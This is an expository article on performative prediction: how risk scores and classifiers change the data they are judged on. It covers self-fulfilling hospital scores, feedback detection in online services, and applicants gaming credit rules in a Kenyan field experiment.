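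A calibration check, which compares predicted with observed risks, would detect the error. The score predicts 60 percent for a group in which 80 percent have a bad outcome, and with about 54 patients that gap is three standard errors wide. But the check doesn't identify the cause, and the usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained score predicts 80 percent, doctors keep withholding treatment, and 80 percent of the group have a bad outcome. The score is now well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.75.

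The practice is realistic, although the numbers are invented. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), reports that studies have shown self-fulfilling predictions directly affect survival in resuscitation.

### Stable, optimal and still harmful

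Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its average loss (prediction error) on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), so retraining returns the same model. The retrained score is stable in this sense. Stability is close to self-confirming equilibrium, although a stable model need not fit its data perfectly. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own use produces.

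A hospital can check whether its model is stable using only the data it has. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is harder to establish because it depends on the data every other model would have produced. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

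Retraining often leads to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges if this factor is below 1. Here ε limits how far the distribution moves per unit change in the model's parameters θ, β limits how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature.

But the stable point can be the worst model available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with an artificial example. In one version, θ lies between −1 and 1, deployment produces the data value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining sets θ to z, so θ shrinks by a quarter each round and approaches the stable point, 0. Each model's loss on the data it produces is −θ²/4. Starting from θ = 1, every retraining therefore raises the loss, from −0.25 toward its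 maximum of 0.

Convergence can also fail where doctors act on a cut-off, because a small change in the score can then cause a large change in treatment. Suppose follow-up visits cut a group's risk of readmission from 60 to 20 percent, and the hospital offers them to patients with a predicted risk above 50 percent. The first score predicts 60 percent, so the hospital offers the visits and the risk falls to 20 percent. The retrained score predicts 20 percent, so the hospital stops the visits and the risk returns to 60 percent. The next retraining starts the cycle again. No stable score exists in this example, and the patients go without visits every other round.

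Even the optimal model can harm patients, because its loss measures prediction error and not health. If a score correctly predicts a risk p, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60 percent and 0.16 at 80 percent. Suppose doctors in the cancer example withhold treatment above a predicted risk of 50 percent. A score that kept the high-risk group in treatment would have to predict 50 percent or less, and its error would be at least 0.25. The score that leads doctors to withhold treatment from these patients is therefore both stable and optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reaching a low loss steering, because the model changes the outcomes into ones that are easier to predict.

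In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) prove that when predictions influence only individual outcomes, a single predictor can encode the best decision rule for many competing objectives. This separates prediction from the choice of goal, so someone still has to choose survival as the objective.

### Which harmful scores still discriminate well

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when deployment raises the AUC and when it harms patients. The two questions have different answers. Suppose treatment lowers the risk by 20 points in both groups, so the untreated risks are 80 and 50 percent.

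| Before the score | With the score | AUC | Bad outcomes per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All treated | Only low-risk patients treated | 0.65 → 0.75 | 45 → 55 |
| All treated | Only high-risk patients treated | 0.65 → 0.55 | 45 → 55 |
| None treated | Only low-risk patients treated | 0.66 → 0.75 | 65 → 55 |
| None treated | Only high-risk patients treated | 0.66 → 0.55 | 65 → 55 |

If a treatment helps both low-risk and high-risk patients, giving it only to low-risk patients widens the gap in outcomes between the groups, and the score's AUC rises or stays the same. Giving it only to high-risk patients narrows the gap. The score does harm when it leads doctors to withhold a treatment that helps or add one that hurts. For example, if everyone used to receive a helpful treatment and doctors now use the score to reserve it for low-risk patients, high-risk patients are harmed, but the score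 still discriminates at least as well as before. This can happen however accurate the score was on the old data.

In the bottom row, a hospital that monitors only the AUC might make the opposite mistake and withdraw a score that prevents ten bad outcomes per 100 patients.

The proof assumes one yes-or-no feature, an unchanged mix of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. If doctors had instead treated half of each group, the risks would have been 70 and 40 percent. Switching to treating only low-risk patients would then raise the AUC from 0.65 to 0.75 without changing the total number of bad outcomes, because the harm to one group would equal the benefit to the other. And if the high-risk share of patients fell from a half to a fifth with no change in treatment, the AUC would fall from 0.65 to 0.60. So a hospital can't infer harm or benefit from the AUC unless it also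 knows who received treatment before and what mix of patients it has now.

The second result concerns calibration. If a score is calibrated on the old data, its prediction for each group equals that group's risk under the old policy. If it is still calibrated after deployment, the prediction also equals the group's risk under the new policy. The two risks are then equal, so for each group either the treatment didn't change or the treatment had no average effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a score is useless for treatment decisions.

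That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the score predicts. If radiotherapy didn't prolong life in one group, withholding it would spare those patients the side effects and leave the score perfectly calibrated. Opposite changes in risk can also cancel out in the average. If withholding treatment raises the risk from 60 to 80 percent for half of a group and lowers it from 60 to 40 percent for the other half, the score stays calibrated even though some patients die who would have lived with treatment.

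The theorem suggests a useful check, which is to keep the original score's predictions after retraining and compare them with actual outcomes. If a group has more bad outcomes than the original score predicted, and nothing else about the patients or their care has changed, the new policy has harmed that group. The second condition is hard to meet over several years, since hospitals adopt new drugs and see different patients.

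### Checks that break the loop, and their costs

A held-out group removes the need to assume that nothing else changed. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that hospitals treat some patients without using the score, then update the score from those patients' outcomes. In the cancer example, about 80 high-risk patients in the held-out group and 80 outside it would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 60 and 80 percent.

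The held-out group must be large enough to update the score accurately, but small enough that few patients lose the benefit of the score. They demonstrate this trade-off on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In a simple version, each of n held-out patients loses a benefit c, and errors in the updated score reduce the benefit to each of the other N − n patients by k/n. The total loss is smallest at n = √(kN/c), so a hospital with four times as many patients needs a held-out group only twice as large.

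If the score helps, the held-out patients miss its benefit. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) object in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that once a score becomes part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk. That objection is weaker while nobody knows whether the score helps, which is also when the hospital most needs to compare patients with and without it.

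Jean Feng and co-workers avoid holding anyone out by monitoring conditional metrics, which track performance within particular groups of patients instead of across all of them. For example, a hospital might follow high-risk patients who still receive treatment, and whose risk should still be 60 percent. But there are fewer such patients when doctors follow the score more closely, and those whom doctors treat against its advice may be unusually strong. Ansari and colleagues note that one of Feng's procedures becomes less effective in simulations as doctors' trust in the model grows.

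Ansari and colleagues instead correct the metrics using an estimate of the treatment's effect. Suppose a score raises alerts for 200 patients, 100 of whom would have a bad outcome without the tool. Doctors treat the 200 patients and prevent 40 of those outcomes. Only 60 bad outcomes remain, so 30 percent of the alerts appear correct. Adding back the 40 prevented outcomes restores the true figure of 50 percent. In their simulations, the corrected metrics closely tracked the true values, while the uncorrected share of correct alerts was off by about 65 percent when the tool raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points.

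The correction requires an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect, and the hospital can't test whether it has accounted for every reason that doctors treat some patients and not others. The correction also assumes that the score influences care only through alerts. If applied to the harmful cancer score, the correction would show that the original predictions were accurate. The estimated effect of the tool itself, ten extra bad outcomes per 100 patients, would be more important.

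In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) suggest recording each prediction and giving it to a second model along with the patient's features. The second model could then forecast outcomes under a score that nobody has deployed yet. They prove that this generally fails if the prediction is a fixed function of the features, because the features and the prediction then always change together. A fixed gain hid the tank's two parameters for the same reason.

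Random variation in the predictions can help separate a score's effect on the outcome from the direct effect of the features. The two effects can also be separated if the score is a more complicated function of the features than the direct effect is. For example, if the outcome is αx + βŷ and the prediction ŷ is x² + x, the coefficient on x² is β. If ŷ is x, only the sum α + β can be recovered. This second method works only if the direct effect of x is linear.

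A third way, which suits hospitals, is to compare patients on either side of a treatment cut-off. Patients with predicted risks of 49 and 51 percent are nearly alike, but only those at 49 percent receive treatment. If bad outcomes jump from 49 to about 70 percent at the cut-off, the lack of treatment is probably the cause. This comparison requires only good records, but it reveals little about how treatment would affect patients at 90 percent risk unless it has the same effect on everyone. In experiments on census data with simulated feedback, recording the prediction made forecasts for a new model more reliable when one of these three conditions held, and less accurate when none did.

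van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether deployment is safe. The hospital gives the score to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. Detecting a rise from 45 to 55 percent with 80 percent power takes about 390 patients per arm if outcomes are independent. If each doctor treats 50 patients and the correlation between outcomes under the same doctor is 0.02, the number roughly doubles, to about 16 doctors per arm. The result applies to the score and cut-off in the trial, so a substantial retraining reopens the question.

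They also recommend models that predict a patient's risk both with and without treatment. In the cancer example, such a model would show doctors the 20 points a patient loses without radiotherapy. But if every earlier patient received radiotherapy, the hospital's records contain no information about the untreated risk, so that information has to come from a trial or another hospital.

### How far hospitals have got

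Chang and colleagues found that 79 percent of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some models after deployment in 2024, and 58 percent did so for all or most of them. Another 18 percent of respondents didn't know. A 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, states that only 58.1 percent of hospitals monitored their models at all, apparently mistaking the "all or most" figure for the total. Even the 79 percent figure is weak evidence that hospitals are protected against self-fulfilling scores, since a hospital that tracks only the AUC can count as monitoring.

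There is little published evidence about monitoring in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 eligible studies of clinical AI after development, only some of which covered systems in live use. Most of the evidence from live systems came from rich countries, with an emphasis on radiology. The review excluded preprints and hospitals' internal reports, so it may miss work that hospitals do but don't publish.

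*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) describes a silent stage in which the model runs on current patients before doctors see its output. This stage can reveal that a score works poorly for local patients or would produce too many alerts. The harmful cancer score would still pass, with an AUC of 0.65 and perfect calibration, because every patient would still be receiving radiotherapy. Once doctors act on the predictions, the paper recommends evaluating how the whole workflow affects outcomes, ideally with randomisation.

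## A classifier that varies its predictions to measure its own influence

A hospital trial that gives a risk score to some doctors and not others needs hundreds of patients, and its result may no longer hold once the model is retrained. An online service may classify thousands of cases a day, so it can experiment by varying its predictions. Suppose a shop's website predicts which visitors are runners and shows them a page of running shoes. People return more often when the page suits them, so the classifier affects who visits next.

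### Why a drift detector can't name the cause

Engineers monitor such systems with drift detectors. Some, like ADWIN, test for a shift in the average of a recorded quantity, and others, like DDM, test for a rise in the classifier's error rate. If the share of runners among visitors rises from 50 to 60 percent, the city may have announced a marathon, or the classifier may have drawn the runners back. A detector has only the log as input, and as with the tank, the log can be the same for both causes.

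In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested both detectors on simulated data in which predictions were the only possible cause of change. With a classifier that used a simple threshold, ADWIN reliably detected all but the weakest influence. DDM never did, because the classifier's error rate fell as the cases it got right became more common. With a classifier that guessed at random, neither detector worked reliably, since random guesses don't favor any kind of case for long enough to change the mix. Even when ADWIN correctly detects a change, its alarm doesn't show whether the cause was an outside event, such as a marathon, or the classifier's own influence.

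### A checkerboard of predictions

Their alternative is to set the classifier aside for a while and label cases by a fixed pattern. In the shop, every visitor under 40 might get the running page and everyone else the ordinary page. The two groups swap pages after each trial period until the experiment ends.

Suppose half the visitors under 40 are runners at the start. The running page brings runners back, so by the end of the first trial they make up 60 percent of the group, and the share of correct labels has risen by 10 points. After the swap, the labels are correct for the non-runners instead. The ordinary page brings non-runners back, so the share of correct labels rises from 40 to 50 percent. It rises in both trials because the influence changes direction with the labels. If a marathon were adding 10 points to the runners' share in every trial, the share of correct labels in this group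 would rise in the first trial and fall in the second.

The method compares the first 100 and last 100 cases of each trial. For each class, it records in one list how much the share of correct labels changed, and in another how much the share of incorrect labels changed. Whether it raises an alarm depends on a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one list tend to be larger than those in the other.

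### What the checkerboard detected

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with 100,000 cases, usually divided into trials of 1,000, and set the test's false-alarm rate at 1 percent. The cases come from clusters, each with a weight that determines how often it supplies the next case. When a prediction matches the cluster's target, the cluster's weight rises or falls by a fixed amount, which is the strength of the influence. Starting weights average 0.5, so at a strength of 0.001, one match makes cases from that cluster about 0.2 percent more or less common.

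| Strength | Detected, matches make similar cases rarer | Detected, matches make one class more common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The weakest influence was indistinguishable from none. Longer trials raised the detection rate at every strength, because the influence had more time to build up. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of these strengths resembles a real system.

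False detections, shown in the top row, ranged from 0 to 20 percent across the experiments. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this promising, but the test was supposed to allow 1 percent. At a true rate of 1 percent, five or more false detections in 50 runs would happen in about one of every 7,000 experiments. One likely cause is that the Mann–Whitney test assumes the two lists are independent. They aren't, because the shares of correct and incorrect labels add up to 1, so each change in one list is the negative of a change in the other. By a rough calculation, this dependence alone would raise the false detection rate to about 7 percent for each class. Testing whether the average change in a single list is zero would avoid the problem.

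They then added exogenous changes. In one experiment, every cluster jumped to a random new position at certain moments. The detection rate stayed low when the predictions had no influence. When they did have influence, the rate fell only moderately until the jumps came more often than once per trial, and then it fell sharply. Slow movement of the clusters did little harm. But they point out that a cluster drifting from one labelled region to another within a trial can cause a false alarm or hide a real influence.

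A regular cycle could also mislead the test. If each trial lasts a day and runners shop mainly in the evening, the share of runners rises during every trial in whichever age group has the running page, and the test for that class raises an alarm. An engineer could spot this by checking the other class, where the share of correct labels would fall every day. An influence that rewards correct labels in both classes would raise both shares.

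The method works much less well alongside a classifier that is already influencing its data. Here some cases, picked at random, go to the threshold classifier and the rest to the checkerboard:

| Share of cases given to the classifier | Detected, two wide regions | Detected, four narrower regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |

The classifier keeps reinforcing the same clusters until they dominate, and after that, swapping labels barely changes the mix. This resembles the stable state of a retrained hospital score, where the model's influence is large but the data no longer change. Narrower regions help because some cases on each side of the classifier's threshold always get the opposite label, which slows the reinforcement. But they can also hurt if an influenced visitor brings in people different enough to fall into another region. Gower-Winter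 and colleagues suggest starting with the checkerboard alone and gradually handing cases to the classifier.

In further tests, they added simulated influence to real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on data about water quality and loans, except when the influence was weakest. On credit-card payments, of which 0.172 percent are fraudulent, the method never detected the influence. A window of 100 payments contains a fraud only about one time in six.

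### Testing before deployment

The checkerboard tests for changes in which cases arrive. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) tests whether a prediction changes the outcome of the case it concerns, before anyone trains a model. The method is to assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, wait for the outcomes, and compare the two groups with a chi-squared test. The coin toss is essential because an expert would sort the cases by their likely outcomes, so the groups would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

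They work out the required sample under three sets of assumptions. In the simplest, the outcome depends only on the prediction. In the second, a prediction shifts a case's features toward or away from a linear decision boundary, and the side where it lands determines the outcome. In the third, a correct prediction always leads to the outcome the case was heading for, and a wrong one sometimes changes it. All three lead to the same formula. If the outcome occurs at rate p₀ after a prediction of 0 and p₁ after a prediction of 1, with average p, then each group needs

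N = 3.841 × 2p(1 − p) / (p₀ − p₁)²

cases at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. For example, suppose half of all students are heading for a pass, and a wrong prediction changes the result of one student in ten. The pass rates are then 45 and 55 percent, and N is about 190.

Gower-Winter and Krempl describe N as the minimum number of cases for reliable detection, but a test with N cases has a power of only about 50 percent, as does one sized by the formula for the idle actuator. A power of 80 percent requires twice as many cases.

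| Outcome rates in the two groups | N from the formula | Cases per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 40 | 82 |
| 50% and 55% | 766 | 1,566 |
| 50% and 51% | 19,200 | 39,200 |
| 0.50% and 0.55% | 160,000 | 328,000 |

They use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for settings where N exceeds the number of available cases. With 100 cases per group and outcomes near 50 percent, this region includes every difference below about 14 percentage points. With 10,000 per group, it still includes differences below 1.4 points. A hospital could detect the effect of withholding radiotherapy in the last section's example, but it might never see enough patients to detect a one-point effect.

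The example with real data comes from a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random. It treats an item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome, though a position on a page is not really a prediction. Position significantly affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of samples of 100,000. The example shows how the test behaves when outcomes are rare.

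A negative result is weak evidence even from a large sample, because opposite effects on different people can cancel out in the average, as they can with a hospital score. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that their test can establish an influence but can't rule one out. The test also works only if people respond to the random predictions as they would to real ones, but a teacher who knows about the coin toss probably won't.

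### When the world drifts as well

A deployed model usually faces its own influence and outside changes together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent the data at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ.

D(θ) is the distribution that arises in response to the deployed model θ, Pₜ is an outside distribution that can change at any time, and the weight αₜ is the share of the data that comes from Pₜ. The performatively stable model now changes with Pₜ and αₜ, so retraining has to keep up with those changes.

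Without outside drift, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, the factor from the last section. Lee and Zrnic show that the mixture reduces this factor to (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1.5, convergence isn't guaranteed for a purely performative system, but an outside share of 40 percent lowers the factor to 0.9. Their guarantee requires the factor to stay below 1 even at the smallest outside share, so it no longer holds if the share falls to 20 percent in a single round, which raises the factor to 1.2. When the condition holds, the total excess loss compared with the stable models is at most proportional to the initial distance plus the total distance the stable model moves. A steady outside component therefore helps retraining, but if the component jumps every round, the retrained model can fail to ever catch up with the stable one. Their simulations with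 credit data show both effects.

The paper takes the weights as given in advance throughout. One of its algorithms uses αₜ to set its step size, but the paper doesn't estimate αₜ, and passive data generally isn't enough to do so. For example, if 40 percent of visitors buy something, the whole population may be responding to the model and buying at that rate. Or half may be responding, with 60 percent of them buying, while 20 percent of the other half buy for unrelated reasons.

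Retraining adds some information if the outside part stays fixed. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with long predictions. Each retraining sets

new prediction = s + b × old prediction,

where s reflects the video's quality and b the platform's influence. If the predictions are 10, 11 and 11.5 minutes, the second change is half the first, so b = 0.5 and s = 11 − 5 = 6. Two retrainings reveal the influence and also where the predictions will settle, at 12 minutes. With real samples, it is best to do this early, because the changes shrink as the predictions settle and noise soon swamps their ratio.

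The calculation fails if s can drift. A platform with no influence, b = 0, would produce the same three predictions if s were 11 at the first retraining and 11.5 at the second. Hardt notes that successive changes then isolate the influence only if we restrict how s and b may vary.

The platform could solve this by raising the prediction by one minute for a random half of its videos. Outside drift affects both halves alike, so the raised half gets half a minute more watch time on average if b = 0.5, and no more if b = 0. In the mixture model, a comparison like this measures the response multiplied by 1 − αₜ. It doesn't reveal αₜ, but the platform only needs the product to predict the effect of a small change to its model. The two halves must not affect each other. If promoting one video takes viewers from another, the comparison exaggerates the influence.

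### The price of a wrong prediction

With two equally common classes, the checkerboard mislabels about half the cases it handles, or 50,000 out of 100,000. In a shop, this means some visitors see the wrong shoes. A bank that used it on card payments would block about 49,900 legitimate payments in 100,000 and let through half the fraud. In the simulations, the bank would have learned nothing from doing this. Gower-Winter and colleagues state that another method is needed where deliberate errors are infeasible or unethical.

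In lending, random predictions would mean random interest rates, which regulation doesn't currently allow, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out. In medicine, researchers can sometimes randomise the treatment instead of the prediction. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider this for a readmission score in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Patients would be assigned at random to a follow-up appointment within five days or to ordinary discharge, which is defensible while doctors don't know which patients benefit from the appointment. This measures only the score's influence through the appointment, so it would miss the effect of a nurse watching high-risk patients more closely.

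If small errors are tolerable, a service can add a little noise to its real predictions instead of replacing them. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) regresses each case's next prediction on the noise added to the last one. Since the noise is independent of everything else, any relation between the two must come from feedback, and engineers can detect it without knowing how it arises. The paper tests this on logs from a search engine's classifier, with simulated feedback, and recovers the feedback's approximate shape. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a 50 percent prediction by about 2.5 percentage points, so few decisions change.

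Small noise makes the test longer, as with the idle actuator. If predictions naturally vary by 0.5 from one period to the next and 5 percent of any change carries over, the effect reaches three standard errors after 90,000 predictions. More noise would shorten the test but, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes, it makes the published predictions worse. Like a small test command to a motor, small noise also can't show the effect of a large change, such as switching to a new classifier that disagrees with the old one on many cases.

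## Loan applicants who adapt to the scoring rule

Loan applicants can respond to a scoring rule before it scores them, by changing whatever it measures, whereas visitors to the shoe shop respond to a page after the classifier has chosen it. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of borrowers who alter their payment patterns to get a better score, which breaks the correlations that the bank learned from old records. The relation between an applicant's record and the risk of default now depends on the scoring rule, which is the bank's policy.

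*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game with two moves. A "Jury" publishes a classifier, then a "Contestant" who knows the classifier may change their features at a cost. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features. The Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so changing features to gain acceptance is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.

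One of their examples is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Suppose the right cut-off is 100 books, each extra book costs a family 0.1, and families will spend anything less than 2 to get in. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, families with 81 or more will buy enough books to qualify. If it publishes 119 instead, a family with 100 books will buy 19 more for 1.9, but a family with 99 would have to spend 2, so it won't. The school then admits exactly the right children, though families buy many books that go unread. But if books cost only 0.05, families with as few as 80 will reach 119, so the school has to know the cost to set the right cut-off.

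Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal classifier when the cost has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a classifier that is only locally best is also intractable, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little. However, they assumed the spammers' costs rather than measuring them.

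### How far an applicant moves

Suppose a lender's score is β times some feature x, plus a constant. An applicant whose natural level of the feature is x₀ gains one unit per score point and pays (c/2)(x − x₀)² to change it. The applicant's best choice is

x = x₀ + β/c.

With c = 2, a weight of 1 shifts the feature by 0.5 and a weight of 2 shifts it by 1. If the lender wants to predict x₀ itself, the data collected under the first rule fit x₀ = x − 0.5. Under the second rule, this model is wrong by 0.5 for everyone, although nothing outside the lender has changed.

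The lender could repair that error by changing the constant. A harder problem arises when applicants differ in how easily they can change the feature, because a high value may then reflect either a high natural level or a greater ability to game the rule. Suppose half of the applicants have c = 2 and half have c = 0.5, independently of their natural levels, which have variance 1. Suppose also that the lender always corrects the constant for the average shift.

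| How the lender chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to data from before the rule | 1 | 0.56 |
| Retrain until the weight stops changing | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Allow for the response in advance | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The retrained rule is performatively stable, like the retrained hospital score. It still isn't the best rule, because each retraining treats the applicants' latest behavior as fixed. A lender who accounts for how applicants respond knows that a lower weight would also reduce the gaming.

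Retraining can do much worse than this. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulate a rule with three features, the most predictive of which is also the easiest to change. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining then alternated between two kinds of rule. Each had an error below 2 on the data used to fit it, but their errors in use were about 1,500 and 4,200. A rule that allowed for people's responses had an error of about 7 both on the training data and in use.

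### What stays the same when behavior changes

To account for how applicants respond to the rule, the lender needs parts of the mechanism that don't depend on it. In this model, those parts are the applicants' natural levels, their costs and their wish for a high score. If these stay the same when the rule changes, the lender can predict behavior under a weight that nobody has tried.

The lender can't determine both the natural level and c from data collected under a single rule. If the feature averages 3.5 at a weight of 1, the natural level may be 3 with c = 2, or 2.5 with c = 1. At a weight of 2, the average would be 4 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The lender can therefore tell the two cases apart by assigning weights of 1 and 2 to applicants at random. Random assignment also keeps outside drift, such as holiday spending, from distorting the comparison. If the two groups' averages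 differ by 0.5, then 1/c is 0.5 on average.

The model also assumes that changing the feature doesn't change the outcome. Buying books without reading them fits this assumption, but studying for an exam doesn't, because it raises both the grade and the student's knowledge. If a rule leads borrowers to save more, some of the rise in their scores may reflect a real fall in risk.

### Paying people in Nairobi to use their phones differently

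Björkegren and colleagues estimated these costs in a field experiment. Many Kenyan lenders set credit limits from data about how applicants use their phones, and applicants have learned to exploit this. In one case the paper cites, a fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, from calls and texts to battery level. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid participants according to rules that mimicked a credit score. In control weeks, the payment didn't depend on phone use, so the researchers could measure how people normally used their phones. In other weeks, each participant received a randomly chosen payment or deduction for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US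 cents) for every incoming call.

The estimated costs give the change that the model predicts when a rule pays one cent per action:

| Behavior | Estimated c (cents per action²) | Predicted weekly change at 1 cent per action |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

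Some of these estimates are rough. For example, a direct regression estimates the response of texts sent at 24.5 per cent of payment, with a standard error of 16. Behavior generally changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula requires, but people responded less to deductions. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th.

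In the final weeks, the app used full scoring rules. Participants might read that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person an ordinary rule or a manipulation-aware one, and either disclosed the rule or hid it. The ordinary rule for income added 0.625 cents per call made and 0.065 per text received, and deducted 0.395 per text sent. The manipulation-aware rule dropped texts received, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107, and added a deduction for evening texts, which are harder to change.

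The error here is the typical gap between what a person received and what they should have received given their true characteristic, averaged over all the targets:

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks (calculated) | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule in use, kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule in use, disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The ordinary rule looks slightly better on the control data, so a lender who compared the two on old records would pick the wrong one. Once the researchers disclosed the rules, the aware rule's error was 11 percent lower than the ordinary rule's (p = 0.021). Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 percent, but switching to the aware rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3 percent. For income alone, the difference between the disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.495).

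The average advantage may overstate what a typical lender would gain. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in their online appendix that they chose the targets partly because the two rules differed enough, a criterion they added after registering their plan. Phone use also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and in intelligence scores. For those two targets, even a rule that nobody manipulated would reduce the typical error by only about 1.5 percent compared with paying everyone the same.

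The experiment also tests whether the costs are stable enough to predict behavior under a new rule. For the disclosed aware rule, which was designed to limit gaming, the model predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed ordinary rule, which invited more gaming, it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. The model ranked the two rules correctly, but a lender shouldn't rely on these cost estimates for rules that offer large rewards for easily changed behavior.

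People's behavior depends on whether they know the rule, as well as on their costs and goals. When the rule was secret, 61 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the rule penalized. When it was disclosed, 75 percent went in the direction it rewarded. A lender who keeps the rule secret therefore has to predict what applicants will believe about it, and those beliefs can change quickly if somebody works out the rule.

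Most lenders can't give the same applicant a different rule every week. The researchers therefore reestimated the costs using one randomly chosen week per person. The average over many such samples correlated almost perfectly with the full estimates, though any single sample would be much noisier. They also asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, even these guesses substantially improved the rule for income but made no real difference to the rule for intelligence.

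### What a short trial leaves out

Each challenge in Nairobi lasted about six days, but a lender's rule may stay in force for years. Suppose that each week applicants close a fifth of the gap between their current behavior and their best response. With c = 2 and a weight of 1, the eventual shift is 0.5, but after one week it is only 0.1. An analyst who mistook that for the full shift would estimate c at 10 and give the feature far too much weight. After ten weeks the shift is 0.45, so a longer trial mostly solves this problem.

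Some responses won't appear in a short trial. If opening a second phone account costs 10 once and brings a benefit worth 1 a week, nobody will do it for a one-week trial, but under a permanent rule the benefit covers the cost in ten weeks. A trial can also exaggerate the response, since somebody who sends 30 extra texts for a week may not keep it up for a year.

Applicants also learn from one another. Suppose c is 2 for people who work out the tricks themselves and 1 for people who have heard them from a friend. If only a few people in a town take part in a trial, few tips circulate, and the randomised trial correctly estimates c = 2 for the participants. Once the whole town faces the rule, tips spread and c falls to 1, so a weight of 2 shifts the feature by 2 instead of 1. A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't reveal this unless it changed how many people in a town face the rule. The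 lender could instead randomise whole towns, but would need many more people, as in a hospital trial that randomises doctors. The Nairobi researchers never gave participants a secret rule for a target after showing them its disclosed rule, but participants could still talk to each other.

Field studies outside lending show how varied these responses can be. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of their paper, cites a study of Chilean fish vendors by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak. Under stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish, the vendors learned how the inspections worked, which helped them evade the ban. In Indonesia, Banerjee and co-workers found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey. A family can hide a television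 without giving it up, so the television's price is a poor measure of how hard it is to game that question.

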